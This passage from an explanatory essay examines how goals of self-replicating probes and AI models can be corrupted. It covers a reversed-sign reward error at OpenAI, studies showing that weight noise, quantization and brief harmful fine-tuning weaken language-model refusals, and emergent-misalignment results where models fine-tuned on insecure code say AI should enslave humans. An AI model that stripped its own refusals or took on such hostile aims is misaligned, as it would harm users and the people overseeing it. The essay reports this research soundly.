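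Yudkowsky prefers a deeper solution, which is to avoid giving an early machine a full description of human values, especially the parts that distinguish death from worse things. The machine would have a limited task and would avoid any effect on the world that its operators had not approved. Reversing its objective would then not direct it towards any outcome worse than paperclips, because it would lack the information needed to identify one. If it learned from labelled examples, people could give death and everything worse the same label, "bad".

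The raters' instructions at OpenAI did the opposite by singling out one kind of text as especially bad. Had raters treated explicit text like any other text that wasn't happy, the reversed model would not have been especially rewarded for writing it, but a model trained as intended would also have been penalized less for it. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, another copy of Yudkowsky's essay, makes the same objection to the general proposal, arguing that a machine that can't tell death from something worse would have no basis for choosing between them if it ever had to. Another reader doubts that a machine could learn what people value without also learning what they dislike, since valuing something means preferring it to an alternative.

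These problems are less serious for a survey probe, which doesn't need to know much about human values. If its goal is to survey as many planets as possible, a sign error would make it survey as few as possible, which it can achieve by doing nothing. If a separate routine makes the copies, its descendants will spread without surveying anything. The error would change the probe's goal and ruin its mission, but the result would be very different from the deranged probe that Benford imagined coming home to destroy the biosphere.

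### Whether anyone would notice

The usual reply to fears about sign errors is that a machine doing the opposite of its job is easy to spot. OpenAI found the problem as soon as someone looked, and it trained new models. One machine-learning researcher in the forum discussions estimated a less than one-in-a-million chance that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed. The researcher didn't go lower mainly because they distrusted very small probabilities. Such a system would most likely fail to learn, and if it did learn, it would behave badly in obvious ways long before it was clever enough to hide anything.

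The reply is convincing for errors that exist from the start of training, provided that somebody is watching and can stop the machine. At OpenAI, people were watching but could not stop the training. Ziegler and colleagues proposed a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line, and said it would have let any rater stop the training. This implies that raters saw the output during the run. According to OpenAI, ratings in such runs typically came back within about 30 minutes. When raters rejected the text, the program used their rejections as training data. According to Jai and Writer, the more firmly the raters objected, the better the reward model became at recognising what they disliked, and the harder the reversed objective pushed GPT-2 towards it.

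Others in the discussions worry more about errors that appear after deployment. A programmer might change the meaning of a database setting without updating every program that reads it, and a system that is still learning would then start to work against its own target. Careful teams test for such errors, but serious accidents in complex systems usually happen because several safeguards fail at once.

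A copying error in a probe always occurs after deployment, so testing the first probe on Earth can't catch it. Only the parent or another machine nearby could detect that a new copy was doing the opposite of its job. A trial run before release should reveal such a large error, but the parent must also be able to stop the copy. The trial would be less likely to reveal a smaller change in the copy's goal, such as an offspring limit of 3 instead of 2, which would not show until the copy started on a third offspring.

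## Language models with disturbed weights

If a trained network runs a probe, an error could also occur in the network's finished weights. The network's aims depend on billions of numbers together, not on a line of code, so no single symbol can reverse them as one did in the sorting routine. The best-studied networks of this kind are large language models. Developers train most of them to refuse harmful requests, such as a request to write a computer virus. Refusal is only a small part of what people would call values, but experimenters can measure it separately from ability.

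### Adding noise and keeping two scores

To add noise to a network, a program draws a random number for every weight, usually from a bell curve centred on zero, and adds it to that weight. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, write the disturbed network as

θ + α × d

where θ is the list of original weights, d is a list of random numbers and α sets the strength of the noise. They scale d so that, in each layer of the network, it is as long as the layer's own weights. (The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares.) At α = 0.1, the noise is a tenth as large as the weights it disturbs.

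This is much harsher than most copying errors. A bit flip changes one weight, whereas noise changes all of them.

The experimenters then test each disturbed model in two ways. They measure its ability with exam questions that have known answers, and they measure its refusals by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it complies with. The simplest method of counting is to search each answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and treat any answer without one as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is nonsense. Other methods use a second model to judge whether the answer is harmful.

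### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues added random noise to the weights of four open models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), each with seven or eight billion weights, and sent 80 harmful requests to each altered version. The models kept refusing when the noise was small, whatever its direction, but beyond a certain strength refusals failed almost all at once. Peng and colleagues call the region around the original weights where refusals hold a "safety basin". It was wider in a Llama-2 model with 13 billion weights than in the one with seven billion.

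Ability followed a different pattern. Peng and colleagues summarise it as highest at the original weights and declining gradually in every direction, but in their detailed results, moderate noise did not reliably lower Llama-2's exam scores. Its score in abstract algebra peaked at α = 0.2, and its score in US foreign policy was slightly higher at α = 0.15 than with no noise.

Some of the refusing depended on the system prompt, a hidden text that developers often put in front of every conversation. Across noise strengths up to 0.5, and excluding versions that refused nothing, disturbed copies of an early Mistral model refused an average of 74% of harmful requests with their usual prompt and 21% without it. With Llama-2's prompt, which explicitly rules out harmful content, they refused 86%. A probe could likewise keep part of its goal in a readable file and part in its weights, and an intact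 file could make up for some damage to the weights.

### Basins for ability too

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, disturbed the weights of newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well as for refusals. They disagree with Peng and colleagues, who thought the basin shape was unique to safety. Inside a basin, a model often worded its answer differently but still got it right, much like the bubble sort mutants that printed different spacing.

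The disagreement may come partly from scoring. Chen and colleagues marked each finished answer as right or wrong, so a score changed only when there was enough noise to change an answer. When they used tests based on the probability the model assigned to the right answer, the basin disappeared and the scores changed smoothly.

The relative size of the basins matters more here than their shape. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as large as the one for general ability, and the coding basin was smaller, so increasing noise would damage coding before refusals. In Mistral, the safety basin was much smaller than the one for general ability, so some levels of noise left the model generally competent but less likely to refuse.

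Chen and colleagues also tested how well a few random directions represent all the others. For one Qwen model and one noise strength, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave refusals completely unchanged. Testing about 44 random directions and finding no change in refusals would be enough to support that statement. This is reassuring about a typical disturbance, but up to one direction in ten could still change refusals. In the invented probe programme, with 100,000 faulty copies, even much rarer exceptions would matter.

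### Noise, rounding and refusals

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that refusals weakened even under fairly mild disturbances. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct with three strengths of noise and with quantization, which rounds numbers to save memory. Four-bit quantization leaves each weight only 16 possible levels. Like noise, it changes nearly every weight a little, though its errors are not random.

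They judged the same answers in three ways. One classifier checked whether the model had carried out the harmful request, another checked whether the answer was unsafe, and the third method counted answers without refusal phrases. Ability is the average score on 11 tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Model and disturbance | Ability | Request carried out | Judged unsafe | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
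| Llama-3, original | 67.8 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Weakest noise | 64.9 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 |
| Strongest noise | 59.9 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 65.3 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| Weights and signals rounded to 4 bits | 56.0 | 25.7 | 37.0 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2, original | 68.4 | 29.7 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| Weakest noise | 65.0 | 31.4 | 32.7 | 33.1 |
| Strongest noise | 59.6 | 24.9 | 39.0 | 39.9 |
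| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 66.2 | 27.7 | 28.3 | 33.3 |
| Weights and signals rounded to 4 bits | 31.3 | 0.0 | 72.3 | 100.0 |

Rounding Llama-3's weights lowered its ability score by 2.5 points and nearly doubled the share of harmful requests it carried out. Rounding had no similar effect on Qwen2, which had refused less often to begin with.

The last row shows that a single measure can mislead. Rounding both the weights and the signals passing through the network destroyed Qwen2's ability to predict ordinary text, so the model was not viable in this report's terms. It scored as 100% unsafe on the phrase count, because gibberish contains no refusals, and as perfectly safe on the strictest measure, because gibberish does not help anyone do harm.

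Liu and colleagues' results for Llama-3 seem to conflict with those of Peng and colleagues, who ranked its basin the best of their four models, but the two groups used different tests. Peng and colleagues gave Llama-3 the protective Llama-2 prompt, and it failed to refuse only 0.4% of the requests in their full collection of 520. Liu and colleagues' requests were harder for it, since it carried out 10.7% of them before any disturbance. Noise may make the model comply with requests that it only just refuses long before it affects the clear cases. The two groups also scaled their noise differently, so the noise strengths are not comparable.

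### Ability without refusal

At least some models seem to have a range of weight disturbance in which ability survives while refusals weaken. Mistral has such a range, and the rounded Llama-3 is within one.

Peng and colleagues disturbed Llama-2's weights and asked it to add up two years of a company's spending and to write a tutorial on making viruses. At α = −0.25, it still got the sum right but no longer refused to write the tutorial, and began it. At α = 0.25, in the opposite direction, it still refused to write the tutorial, but its reply called the spending question unclear instead of giving the sum. At 0.5 in either direction, it produced gibberish.

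However, the virus tutorial was not very alarming. Its first step was to identify the needs of the person or organisation you are trying to help, which sounds like general advice on starting a project. The model had stopped refusing, but it may also no longer have understood the subject. Liu and colleagues' figures suggest that this is common. Under the strongest noise, the share of Llama-3's answers without a refusal phrase rose by 15 points, but the share that carried out the request rose by only 6.

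Noise can also strengthen refusals. Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2 with prompts that attackers had designed to get around its training. Only a handful worked on the original model, and even fewer worked on some slightly disturbed versions, probably because the attackers had fitted the prompts closely to the original weights.

It is doubtful whether weaker refusal amounts to changed values. A disturbed model that helps with a virus is still doing what its user asks, which it was also trained to do. Like the fruit flies without a working Transformer protein, it has lost a restraint that suppressed an older behaviour. Losing a restraint could still be enough to turn a probe into a predator.

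But a model with a new aim should pursue it consistently, and Llama-3 carried out only 16.7% of the harmful requests under the strongest noise, up from 10.7%. That looks more like an impaired rule than a new one. The tests also measure only what a model does when someone asks for harm, so they would not detect a model that had begun to seek harm on its own.

### Training that changes conduct

Researchers can easily train a model to behave differently while remaining competent. Peng and colleagues trained Llama-2 for five passes over ten harmful examples, and its failures to refuse rose from 0.2% to 85%. Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model on harmful examples for ten steps. It learned to begin its answers with an agreeable phrase, and its refusals fell sharply while its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

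The damage may also be shallower than it looks. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after further training on ordinary instructions, which often weakens refusals. They scored texts by how improbable they were under each model. For a Llama-3 model, the correlation between scores before and after training was 0.995 for harmful texts and about 0.5 for ordinary ones. They conclude that training displaces safety behaviour without erasing it. The correlation isn't enough to show this, because it would stay high even if every harmful text became equally more probable, but the conclusion is consistent with the fact that a little training can restore refusals.

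Losing refusals is a fairly narrow change. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes a broader one. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The examples contained nothing about politics, people or AI. Yet on a selected set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave malicious or hostile answers about 20% of the time. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice in reply to harmless requests. The original model did not do this, and neither did a model trained on the same code in examples where the user asked for insecure code for a class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to matter as well as the code itself.

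This is closer to a changed goal than weaker refusal is, because the model gave harmful answers that nobody had requested. But most of its answers were normal, so it did not consistently pursue a hostile aim.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues later showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, that the necessary change can be small. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. The effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights. In a larger model, they produced it by adjusting a single table of weights with a correction built from two lists of numbers.

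A small change to the weights can therefore turn an ordinary model into a competent one with worse conduct. But in all these cases training found the change, whereas a copying error alters weights at random. Training compares the model's output with examples and calculates how to adjust each weight to bring the output closer to the examples.

### The geometry of a random change

A language model's weights define a point in a space with n dimensions, one per weight. Since n is in the billions, the weights could change in a great many directions. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

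Take one random direction and measure its overlap with each of n perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these overlaps add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square averages 1/n, and a typical overlap is

1/√n

For a model with 8 billion weights, √n is about 89,000. A random change therefore typically overlaps any particular direction by about 1 part in 90,000. (Peng and colleagues give the average size as √(2/(πn)), which is about 20% smaller.)

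Suppose that a training run removes refusals by moving the weights some distance in one direction. Random noise of the same total length would typically move them only 1/90,000 as far in that direction, and half the time it would move them backwards. To cover the whole distance, the noise would typically have to be about 90,000 times as long as the training step, and its movement in other directions would probably wreck the model first. The distance that noise moves the weights in the training direction roughly follows a bell curve, so the chance that noise of the original length moves them even ten times the typical distance the right way is about 1 in 10²³.

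Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction in which to change a model's weights. A small step in that direction destroyed every ability they tested, while random noise of the same length had no noticeable effect. This difference explains how models can tolerate so much noise but so little harmful training.

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the direction of a weight change matters. The paper defines an alignment direction, which leads from a model without safety training to the same model with it, and a harmful direction, found by training on harmful examples. Llama-2's weights could move a long way in the alignment direction without making the model unsafe, but only a short way in the harmful direction. The paper calls this a narrow safety basin.

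Yang and colleagues go further and treat every direction perpendicular to the alignment direction as dangerous. That can't be right as a general rule, because almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to it, and Peng and colleagues found random directions mostly safe. The danger lies in particular directions that training can find. Yang and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.0085 between the alignment direction and random ones, but it should be nearly 900 times smaller in a space of seven billion dimensions. Their figure would be normal for lists of about 9,000 numbers, so they may have compared the weights in small pieces.

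However, the geometric argument gives only the chance of hitting one particular direction, and many different changes might have the same effect. If any combination of m perpendicular directions would produce the behaviour, the noise's typical overlap with them is √(m/n). With 80 million such directions, only 1% of the total, the overlap rises to a tenth. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often noise produces a given behaviour.

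### Noise that changes skills

For some skills, helpful changes are common. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise to the weights of Qwen models of different sizes, without any training, and tested each disturbed version on school mathematics problems. None of the 500 disturbed versions of the smallest model (half a billion weights) did as well as the original, but 64% of the disturbed versions of the largest (32 billion) did as well as their original or better.

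Noise that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, and the disturbed versions' strengths varied more in larger models. When Gan and Isola made several thousand disturbed versions of a three-billion-weight model, picked the best 50 and combined their answers by vote, the score on the mathematics problems rose from 80% to 87%.

Part of the gain was superficial. Under a stricter marking scheme, 19 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format. Another 12 points came from problems it had got wrong.

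A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that the variety comes from training. They trained a simple network to continue several kinds of curve, such as straight lines, waves and sawtooths. When they showed it the start of a straight line and disturbed its weights, different versions continued the line in different ways, following the kinds of curve they had seen in training. A network trained only on straight lines continued the line correctly under nearly all disturbances. In an untrained network, small disturbances had almost no effect on the output. Noise seems to select among behaviours the network has already learned, much as the *fruitless* gene selects among circuits. If so, disturbing the weights of a machine that has learned only one behaviour would be unlikely to produce a different one.

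Gan and Isola suggest that noise might also produce different personalities. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, came close to testing this. They repeated the search on 18 models, looking for versions that were better at mathematics or showed one of nine specific behaviours, including answering in French, talking like a pirate and acting as a grumpy critic. For each behaviour and each model, they generally made 300 disturbed versions at each of three noise strengths, then retested the 20 that scored best on new questions. They counted a version as a success if it remained fluent and scored at least 0.10 above the original.

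For mathematics, an average of 20% of the retested versions succeeded, and 87% in the two best models. For the nine behaviours, the average was 1.3%, and all the successes were in simple matters of form, such as using bullet points or repeating the input. No disturbed version of any of the 18 models adopted the pirate or critic role or switched to French.

The models were capable of all three. When Gröger and colleagues trained a fixed push, a list of numbers added to each layer's signals whatever the input, the same models moved some way towards each behaviour. Across the nine behaviours, a push turned 50 degrees away from its trained direction typically kept half of its effect. The pirate, the critic and French had the narrowest range of pushes that worked.

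The successes in mathematics show a gap in the geometric argument. Gröger and colleagues compared how the successful noise and training on mathematics each changed the signals inside a network, and found a typical overlap of 0.23, thousands of times larger than 1 in 90,000. The noise was random, but many different changes to the weights evidently have similar effects on the signals. Random noise can therefore realistically produce a behaviour that many different weight changes would produce, but not one that only a few would, like the grumpy critic.

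The pirate behaviour is a way of speaking, not an aim, so this is only indirect evidence about d, the chance of a changed aim. One run of the search covers roughly 16,000 disturbed versions per behaviour, and finding none among that many is still compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 5,000. A subtler change might also have fallen below the threshold of 0.10.

### Flipped bits in weights

Unlike noise, a single flipped bit changes only one weight, but the change can be enormous. Suppose a network stores a weight of 0.02 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format in which eight bits set the scale. Flipping the highest of these eight turns 0.02 into about 7 × 10³⁶. Flipping any of the other 15 bits changes the weight by at most 0.3, which is usually a trivial disturbance among eight billion weights.

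*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes how a huge value can spread through the layers as infinities or invalid numbers and can make the model write incoherent text, drift from the subject or stop abruptly. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), experimenters flipped bits in a small model called Phi and tested it on 13 benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 64.0 after one random flip in a weight and 61.9 after two flips in the same weight. The experimenters tried double flips because error-correcting memory can often repair single ones.

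Formats without scale bits tolerate far more flipped bits. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, an old model with 125 million weights, most of them stored as eight-bit whole numbers. Each stored bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. The model collapsed in only 26 trials (5.2%) and stayed close to normal in most of the others. The experimenters examined some of the collapses and found single flips that could cause a collapse on their own. If every collapse came from one such flip, only about one bit in four million would be critical.

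An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can do far more damage with far fewer of them, but copying errors don't choose.

These experiments measured fluency and accuracy. They suggest that viability, v, is close to 1 for a random flip in a network's weights, at least in the whole-number format, but they provide little evidence about d. In the invented blueprint where a tenth of the bits encode goals, the expected number of changed-goal mutants was 10,000 × v × d. With v near 1, d would have to be below 1 in 10,000 to keep that number under one. The geometry makes such a low value plausible for any narrow target. Checking it directly would require tens of thousands of copies, each with one flipped bit, and a behavioral test sensitive enough to detect a new goal in any of them.

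## Designs meant to make every altered copy fail

A single flipped bit usually leaves a neural network running, and it can leave a probe fully working with an offspring limit of 130. But designers can lower v, the chance that an altered copy is viable, by adding a mechanism to stop any copy that differs from the original. Tipler's reply about stillborn mutants relied on such a mechanism. The most detailed proposals come from researchers in molecular nanotechnology, who worried about microscopic machines that would copy themselves atom by atom.

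### Stopping a copy instead of repairing it

Error-correcting codes find the bits that changed and change them back, which lowers the error rate, u. A stopping mechanism only has to detect a change, which is much easier. One extra bit, recording whether the blueprint contains an odd or even number of 1s, is enough to detect a single flip in a blueprint of any length. Locating that flip among a billion bits takes 30 extra bits. Repair can also add errors. If two bits flip, a simple code designed to fix one flip will often change a third bit that was correct.

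Stopping a faulty copy wastes it, but if only one copy in a million is faulty, as in the invented blueprint, the loss would hardly affect a mission. Designers can also repair what they can and then stop any copy that still fails the check.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a checksum that works as an activation key. The new machine computes a number from its blueprint and compares it with the expected number. If the two differ, the machine halts construction, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

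### What a checksum misses

A simple checksum adds up all the bytes in the blueprint and keeps the last eight bits of the total. Flipping one bit changes one byte, and therefore the total, by a power of two from 1 to 128. That is less than 256, so the last eight bits of the total always change. The other checksums in common use also catch every single-bit error.

A checksum that simply adds up the bytes can miss two flips that cancel out, such as when one byte gains 4 and another loses 4. It misses about 7% of cases with two random flips in random data. Cyclic redundancy checks, which engineers use far more often, do better. A 32-bit one also catches any damage confined to a run of 32 bits, which is useful because one particle can flip several neighbouring bits.

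For heavier damage, the chance of passing depends on the length of the check. An n-bit check has 2ⁿ possible values, and a randomly scrambled blueprint is equally likely to produce any of them, so it passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The table shows the worst case, in which all 10¹¹ copies in a galactic mission are scrambled.

| Length of check | Expected number of scrambled copies that pass |
|---|---|
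| 8 bits | 390 million |
| 32 bits | 23 |
| 64 bits | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 256 bits | 10⁻⁶⁶ |

Even the 23 copies that pass a 32-bit check would be harmless, because a random blueprint builds nothing. The dangerous copies are the nearly intact ones, which a checksum catches best. In the invented programme, about 100,000 copies contain one flip, and the check stops them all. If flips are independent, the expected number of copies with two flips is only 0.05. These figures support Wiley's suggestion that a simple checksum might be enough, as long as the check works and the machine compares the right things.

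### Encrypted blueprints

A checksum works only if the machine acts on the result, but encryption could make an altered blueprint unreadable. In an online nanotechnology forum in March 1991, one participant credited the idea of encrypting a replicator's genes to the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. Schneider (1991), in *Re: Hardware Error Checking*, called it an elegant solution and cited Claude Shannon's theorem that coding can make errors as rare as desired. But that theorem concerns error-correcting codes, which lower u. Encryption is meant here to make the remaining errors fatal and doesn't correct any of them.

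Merkle later helped write guidelines for the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology. The guidelines recommend that any replicator carrying its own blueprint "encrypt it such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint", though only some kinds of encryption have this effect.

Long files are usually encrypted with a block cipher, which uses a secret key to turn each block, typically 128 bits, into another block of the same size. *SP 800-38A*, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines several ways, called modes, to apply a block cipher to a long file. In the table, Cⱼ is the jth encrypted block and Pⱼ is the same block after decryption. E is the cipher, D is its inverse, and Tⱼ is a counter that is different for every block. The symbol ⊕ compares two blocks bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they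 match.

| Mode | How the machine decrypts | Effect of one flipped bit in Cⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic codebook | Pⱼ = D(Cⱼ) | Garbles block j |
| Cipher block chaining | Pⱼ = D(Cⱼ) ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁ | Garbles block j and flips one bit in block j + 1 |
| Counter | Pⱼ = Cⱼ ⊕ E(Tⱼ) | Flips one bit in block j |

The last column follows from the formulas, and Mouha (2023) gives the same results. Counter mode offers no protection because the blueprint never goes through the cipher. The cipher only produces a stream of random-looking bits, which the machine combines with the blueprint. Suppose the stream's byte for the offspring limit is 10110100. The limit of two, 00000010, is then encrypted as 10110110. If the first bit flips, the machine reads 00110110 and decrypts it to 10000010, which is 130, the same value that flipping the first bit of an unencrypted limit would produce.

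Chaining has a less obvious weakness. A flipped bit in one block garbles that block but changes only one bit in the next. If the garbled block holds something the probe seldom uses, such as a spare star map, and the next block holds the offspring limit, the mutant may keep working with a new limit. The first block has no predecessor, so the machine combines it with a separate starting value. A flipped bit in that value changes one bit of the first block without garbling anything.

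Even in codebook mode, an error garbles only one of the invented blueprint's 7.8 million blocks. If that block contains instructions, the program will probably crash. But if it contains sixteen one-byte settings, the machine receives sixteen random numbers, all valid. If one of those settings is an offspring limit, it has a 253 in 256 chance of exceeding two. Deliberate attacks also show that partly garbled programs can still run. NIST cites work by Fujita and colleagues, who altered program files encrypted with chaining so that the decrypted files could run an attacker's code. A random error is far less likely to do this.

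To follow the Foresight guideline, designers need a cipher that treats the whole blueprint as one block. NIST calls such a cipher an accordion. Chen, Davidson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Requirements for Cryptographic Accordions* that changing any bit of an accordion's input randomises every bit of its output, in both encryption and decryption. NIST (2025) announced plans to develop three accordions, and slides from NIST (2026) still present them as a proposal.

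Designers could also put a known pattern, such as 32 zeros, at the start of the blueprint before encrypting it. After any alteration, the decrypted pattern would be random and match only once in 2³² cases. If the machine found a mismatch, it could stop before wasting any ore. If it failed to check the pattern, it would still have only a random blueprint to build from, which is encryption's main advantage over a checksum.

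### Brittleness without a check

Freitas and Merkle also want replicators designed so that small changes are fatal in themselves. They quote Yudkowsky's argument that human designs, unlike evolved organisms, contain precise patterns that break easily. They add that designers should specify finished parts, not a recipe for growing them. Changing an early step in a recipe can alter the whole machine, and changing a late one can fine-tune a single part, so a recipe allows a wide range of changes on which evolution can act.

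These are good reasons to expect such machines to evolve poorly, but weaker reasons to expect a single error to be fatal. Schulte and colleagues made random edits to programs that were also written by people, and more than a third of the edits were neutral.

Yudkowsky (2007) explains in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that natural selection builds complex new abilities only if, over many generations, machines differ in ways that they pass on accurately and that affect their reproduction. Encrypting the instructions removes most of these inherited differences. A reader noted in a comment on the essay that a disaster may not require new abilities. If replicators keep copying until a separate circuit stops them, one error that disables the circuit is enough for exponential growth. Full encryption would catch that error if it occurred in the stored instructions, but a design that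 is merely bad at evolving might not catch it.

### Errors that get past the check

A probe's blueprint can change after it passes its check, for instance during a century in flight. The altered probe works as well as it would have without a check. If it gives its offspring the checksum it received from its parent, their blueprints will not match and they will fail, so the altered probe acts on its new aim but has no working offspring. If it instead computes a new checksum from the altered blueprint, its offspring will pass.

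If a parent issues new checksums for a corrupted blueprint, its descendants pass the check and are fully viable. Encryption fails in the same way if a machine decrypts its blueprint, suffers an error and encrypts the result for its offspring. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by having each machine pass on a copy of the original encrypted instructions. Designers could enforce this rule with a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the designers keep the key, no probe can sign an altered blueprint. But a signature would not catch a mistake made before signing, such as OpenAI's reversed sign.

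Freitas and Merkle prefer machines that store no blueprint and instead follow instructions broadcast by a central computer. These machines have no blueprint to miscopy, but an error in the central computer could reach all of them at once. The scheme is better suited to a factory than to machines spread across a galaxy, where instructions could take thousands of years to arrive.

The checker can also fail. Suppose each new machine checks itself, and a flip turns "stop if the numbers differ" into an instruction that never stops anything. The mutant passes its own check despite its altered blueprint, and it works normally. Its aims are unchanged, so the mutation is neutral, but its descendants have no protection against further errors. If the mutant arises in the fourth generation and has 3.5 billion descendants, about 3,500 of them will acquire new errors that nothing stops. The expected number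 of these errors that fall in goal code is 0.0035 if that code is a thousand bits long, and 350 if the aims are spread over a tenth of the blueprint. A parent that checks each copy before releasing it would catch the first flip, because the parent's own checker still works. Other errors in the checker would make it reject every copy, so the line could not reproduce. Errors in a decryption key or routine are also usually fatal, because the machine then reads nonsense.

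A safeguard in genetically modified tobacco has a similar weak point. Freitas and Merkle describe plants with one gene that stops seeds from germinating and another that suppresses the first. When these plants cross with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the seeds do not germinate. A mutation that broke the suppressor would also prevent germination, but a mutation that broke the first gene would leave a healthy plant with no safeguard.

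A bit flip can also change the copy of a goal in a processor's working memory while leaving the stored blueprint intact. The probe still works and pursues the wrong goal until it reloads the right one, but its offspring are normal. If its limit changes from 2 to 130, it may build 130 offspring that each stop at two. Its line of descendants is then 65 times its planned size but grows no faster afterwards. Reloading the limit from error-checked storage before building each offspring would reduce the risk. This does not work for the weights of a network that keeps learning, because those weights are supposed to differ from the blueprint.

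Finally, machines can inherit faults that are not in their data. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who imagines a badly built robot arm that tends to build other arms with the same defect. Yudkowsky compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A machine with such a fault is viable if its tools still work, and a checksum would not detect the fault. Yudkowsky expects these faults to have little effect on reproduction, perhaps speeding up copying by one part in 100 million. But one of Ellery's safeguards, the tail of blank memory cells that limits the number of generations, is a physical part. If a faulty tool made the tail too long and also made more tools with the same fault, every descendant would have a weaker limit even though its blueprint contained no errors.

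### Separate or scattered aims

A small, separate goal module is easy to protect. Engineers can store several copies and check them before every important decision. They can also do the audit that Yudkowsky recommends, which tests the design against all likely errors. A thousand bits allow 1,000 single flips and 499,500 pairs, few enough to simulate. But as with the offspring limit, an error that escapes the checks leaves the machine as competent as before.

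Scattering the aims through the program makes such an error more likely to damage competence too, but in the invented blueprint it also makes g 100,000 times larger. The scattered design would therefore need a v × d about 100,000 times lower to be as safe as the separate one. A reduction that large is conceivable for a single narrow aim in a neural network, but nobody has measured it, and an audit would have to cover about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs of flips. On these numbers, separate storage is the better choice even without the extra checks it allows.

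Adding checks helps less if they can fail together. Jacobstein argues in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) that layers of redundant controls can make replicators arbitrarily safe. If two independent checks each miss one error in a million, both will miss the same error one time in 10¹². But if 1% of the first check's misses come from a faulty chip that also disables the second, both will miss about one error in 100 million.

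Designers might get some of the benefits of both arrangements by making competence depend on intact goals. They could run the goal module through a 256-bit hash, a checksum that changes unpredictably with any alteration, and use the result as the key that decrypts the rest of the program. A flipped bit in the goals would then produce the wrong key, and the machine could not read its instructions for mining, flying or copying itself. This would work even in counter mode, because a wrong key changes the entire stream. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* warns that a kill code linking two behaviours could let one error upset both and leave a working predator, but a wrong key would leave almost nothing working. The protection ends once the machine has decrypted its program. If a goal then changes in working memory, the machine can pursue the new goal with all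 its abilities intact.
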